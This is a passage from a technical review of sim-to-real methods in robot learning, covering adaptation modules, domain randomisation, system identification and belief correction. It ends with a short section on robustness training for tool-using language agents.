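To limit damage to the hardware, Kumar and colleagues did not test the robust baseline on the real robot. They compared RMA there only with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA without its adaptation module. The second comparison favours RMA, because a policy trained to rely on z is at a disadvantage without it. In simulation, RMA without the module did worse than the robust policy.

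The robot weighs 12 kg and trained with loads of up to 6 kg, yet it carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate. Without the module, it stopped moving when the load exceeded 8 kg, though it rarely fell. With the module, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs, even with its feet wrapped in plastic. In one recorded run, the estimate of z changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. On an ordinary wooden floor, however, the robot also walked well without the module.

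Some later methods give up zero-shot generalisation and collect data from the real robot, because its dynamics may lie far outside the simulated range. According to *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), RMA's module is prone to overfitting in that case, so the paper proposes learning one z for all the simulated environments and then optimising it on the real robot. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses a two-legged robot's recorded motion to train a dynamics model, then trains the policy further inside that model.

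*TAM* (Son, Shkurti and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate module to adjust the motor torques so that the robot moves like an ideal version of itself. On a real arm with unknown payloads, this worked significantly better than online system identification and RMA. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadcopter, and then trained one recurrent network to imitate them all, without training it to estimate physical parameters. The network has only 2,084 parameters and flew ten real quadcopters weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg.

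### The case for a robust policy

A robust policy needs no encoder, second training phase or recent history, and it has no estimator that can fail. It performs as well on the first step as on the hundredth. When contexts overlap, it also loses little reward.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained a single memoryless network to race two quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. The smaller drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger one. The network flew both real drones around the track. In simulation, policies trained for one drone crashed in nearly every flight when they controlled the other.

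The researchers also tried giving the network its recent actions, its recent states or the true physical parameters, but none of these clearly improved its reward in simulation. In simulated flights of the same length, policies trained for a single drone passed 46 gates with the smaller drone and 59 with the larger, while the general network passed 40 and 52. Information about which drone it was flying should have let the network recover some of this difference, so it probably failed to learn to use the extra inputs. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training or different settings might help.

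Their flights with the smaller drone also measured how much randomisation reduced performance. The table gives the number of gates passed in 12 seconds. The general network trained on parameter ranges wide enough to include both drones, while the other policies trained on ranges set as percentages around the smaller drone's measured parameters.

| Randomisation | Gates in simulation | Gates in real flights |
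|---|---|---|
| Wide enough for both drones | 42 | 31 |
| ±30% | 41 | 37 |
| ±20% | 43 | 35–36 |
| ±10% | 46 | 38–39 |
| None | 46 | 5–7 |

The policy trained without randomisation matched the best score in simulation but had by far the worst in reality. A little randomisation fixed this, but more made the drone slower. The general network passed about 20% fewer gates than the policy trained with ±10% randomisation.

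The need for randomisation may not show up in simulation. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained without it survived about as often in simulation as one trained with it. On the physical robot, policies trained without randomisation made the robot shake violently and fall at once. *MonoRace* (2026) describes controllers trained with strong randomisation for a drone that raced at champion level. The most reliable controller succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, although the measured forces sometimes differed from the model by more than 30%. Here too, the faster controllers were less robust.

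Eschmann and colleagues explain why memoryless policies become cautious. A steep tilt might be dangerous for a heavy quadcopter but harmless for an agile one. A policy that cannot tell them apart has to level out in both cases, so the agile quadcopter loses time. Widening the range of quadcopters the policy must fly adds more vehicles that need to level out.

The best range of randomisation is therefore somewhere in the middle. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid robot missed its target forward speed by 0.35 m/s with a narrow range, 0.20 m/s with a medium one and 0.27 m/s with a wide one.

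Aljalbout and colleagues credit domain randomisation with some of the best-known successes in robotics, including dexterous manipulation, walking robots and champion-level drone racing. Policies with memory, such as the recurrent one that pushed the puck, also depend on randomisation, so these successes are not all evidence for memoryless policies.

### Combining a visual estimate with evidence from contact

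A walking robot touches the ground several times a second, so its recent motion nearly always contains evidence about the context. An arm that pushes an object gets such evidence only while it touches the object. *Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second source, using GPT-5 to estimate the object's centre of mass from photographs, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

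The rest of the system follows RMA, except that it estimates the centre of mass itself instead of a learned vector. Ten adaptation models each read the last ten observations and output an estimate and a variance. Their combined uncertainty is the variance between the ten estimates, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, plus the average variance they predict, which reflects noise. The policy then receives a weighted average of the two sources:

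θ̂ = (θ_v/σ_v² + θ_a/σ_a²) / (1/σ_v² + 1/σ_a²),

where θ_v and σ_v are the estimate and uncertainty from the photographs, and θ_a and σ_a are those from the adaptation models.

For one block, the photographs gave an estimate of 4.0 cm with an uncertainty of 1.4 cm. If the adaptation models start at 2.0 cm with an uncertainty of 2.8 cm, the photographs get four times the weight of the models, and the combined estimate is 3.6 cm. If some pushing moves the models' estimate to 6.5 cm with an uncertainty of 0.7 cm, the models get four times the weight of the photographs, and the combined estimate is 6.0 cm, compared with a true value of 6.1 cm.

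The main test was to push a T-shaped block into position with a metal weight attached near its top or bottom. The table gives success rates on a real arm, over 21 trials per method with the weight at the top and 24 with it at the bottom.

| Policy | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 24% | 79% |
| Adaptation models only | 14% | 79% |
| Photographs only | 5% | 92% |
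| Phys2Real | 57% | 100% |
| True centre of mass | 90% | 96% |

Knowing the true context value clearly helped when the weight was at the top, raising success from 24% to 90%. However, adapting from contact alone did no better than the robust policy in either position. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models start near the middle of their training range, so the first pushes go wrong and leave the block in unfamiliar positions. Photographs alone gave a value about 2 cm too low, and with this estimate the policy succeeded only once in 21 trials, compared with five times for the robust policy, which uses no estimate.

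The short memory of the adaptation models may also limit the system. In one recorded run, their uncertainty rose again after the arm stopped touching the block, because the last ten observations no longer contained any evidence about the block's centre of mass. The centre of mass had not moved, so a belief that accumulated evidence over the whole episode need not have become less certain.

In a second task, pushing a hammer, both Phys2Real and the robust policy succeeded in all 15 trials. Phys2Real took 78 seconds on average and the robust policy took 91, but times varied by more than 40 seconds from trial to trial, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

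### Measuring the robot before training

Designers can also identify the context before training the final policy. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) asked whether a few measurements of the real system are more useful than wider randomisation. In place of a real pendulum, they used a second simulated one with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the designer assumed that both were 1.0.

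The researchers recorded between 0 and 50 runs of this pendulum under random torques and fitted the mass and length to its motion. They then trained SAC policies on the fitted values alone or on bands of up to ±50% around them, with ten training runs for each combination. Without recordings, the average return was between −771 and −717, whatever the width of the band. Policies trained on the fitted values alone scored about −420 with five recordings, −344 with ten and −337 with fifty. With any recordings, the widest band lowered the return by 165 to 198 points.

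With no measurements, even the widest band did not include the true mass, so Rizvi and Tomar also trained policies on masses and lengths from 0.3 to 3.0, a range that included the true values. These policies had to handle every pendulum in that range, and they scored −749, no better than policies trained on the designer's wrong guess.

The fitted values did not have to be accurate. After fifty recordings, their average error was still 0.64, down from 1.12, although most of the improvement in return had come within the first ten. About five recordings are enough when sensor noise is low, and closer to fifty when it is high.

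The test favours measurement, because the simulator could reproduce the target exactly when given the right mass and length. Those two numbers cannot account for a loose joint or a delayed motor command. Rizvi and Tomar point to two earlier studies with this kind of mismatch that reached different conclusions. In one, training with random forces was competitive with online adaptation. Wide randomisation also helped in the pendulum test when there were no measurements and the designer's guess was especially far off. Measuring first works only if the context stays the same between measurement and use, but a robot may pick up a new object every time.

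### Correcting a belief after a failed attempt

When a robot lifts an uneven bar at the wrong point, the bar tilts, and the direction of the tilt shows where the heavier end is. A reward of zero for the failed lift would not contain that information. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, use the tilt to correct the policy. Their method, SCOUT, has a policy and a dynamics model that share one vector q, the belief about the object. After an attempt with action a from observation o, the method compares the predicted outcome f(q, a, o) with an encoding E(o′) of what actually happened, and updates

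q ← q − α · ∇‖f(q, a, o) − E(o′)‖²,

where α is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to q. It repeats this several times, using all the attempts so far, and leaves the network weights unchanged. The policy then chooses its next action with the new q. CaDM and DALI also learn from prediction error, but only in training. At test time their encoders produce an estimate without checking it against the outcome.

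During training, the policy learns to imitate correct actions using the updated q. This favours updates that improve the next action as well as the next prediction.

The table gives the average number of attempts before success in three simulated tasks with a hidden friction or centre of mass. For the last column, the researchers trained SCOUT on three fifths of the range of hidden values and tested it on the rest.

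| Task | No memory | Earlier attempts as input | SCOUT | SCOUT, unseen values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a brick | 6.39 | 3.92 | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| Push a bar | 7.95 | 4.65 | 4.14 | 6.34 |
| Pick up a bar | 4.96 | 3.36 | 2.83 | 4.56 |

At least three quarters of SCOUT's gain over the memoryless policy came from remembering earlier attempts, which a network can also do by taking them as input. Updating the belief by gradient descent added a smaller improvement. These updates mattered more for doors that might open in any of four ways, where histories ran to 20 steps. On those doors, the memoryless policy succeeded 61% of the time, the policy that took earlier attempts as input 68%, and SCOUT 97%.

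SCOUT did worse on unseen values, even though they lay between values it had trained on, and it lost most of its advantage over the memoryless policy in picking up the bar. However, this comparison favours the memoryless policy, which had trained on the full range.

In tests with a real bar, Li and colleagues compared SCOUT only with a policy that did not adapt. SCOUT needed 1.8 to 2.7 attempts to pick up the bar, depending on where its weight was, and the other policy needed 3.0 to 3.6. For pushing, SCOUT needed 2.1 to 3.7 attempts and the other policy 4.6 to 6.1. These tasks suit adaptation because a failed attempt wastes only time, whereas a racing drone may have no second attempt. The loss from identification in the break-even calculation is therefore small for these tasks.

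### Tool-using language agents

Researchers have applied the same training idea to language models that complete tasks by calling software tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 such tasks in 22 ways. Some alterations change the wording of a request or a tool's description, while others add a confusingly similar tool, make the descriptions misleading or return an error after the first call.

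They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on disturbed tasks and compared it with the same model trained on clean ones. The training included every kind of disturbance except errors after a call. The table gives accuracy on clean tasks, then the drop in percentage points for each kind of disturbance.

| Measure | Clean training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
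| Drop from changed wording | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Drop from similar tools | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Drop from misleading descriptions | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Drop from errors after a call | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Randomised training reduced the loss of accuracy from misleading descriptions by about a quarter and did not noticeably lower accuracy on clean tasks. The drones, by contrast, became more robust but slower. One reason for the difference may be that most of the disturbances in tool use, like a new background colour in a game, leave the right action unchanged.

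Errors after a call are different because the model has to respond to what has just happened. These failures fell from 808 to 702, although the model had never trained on them. The number of times it gave up without making another call fell from about 380 to 240, but it made slightly more wrong calls. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent.

Both models can read the error message before they try again and differ only in their training data, so this is not a comparison between robust and adaptive agents. The tasks also end after one chance to recover, too soon for an agent to learn, for example, that a particular tool keeps failing and that another would be a better choice.
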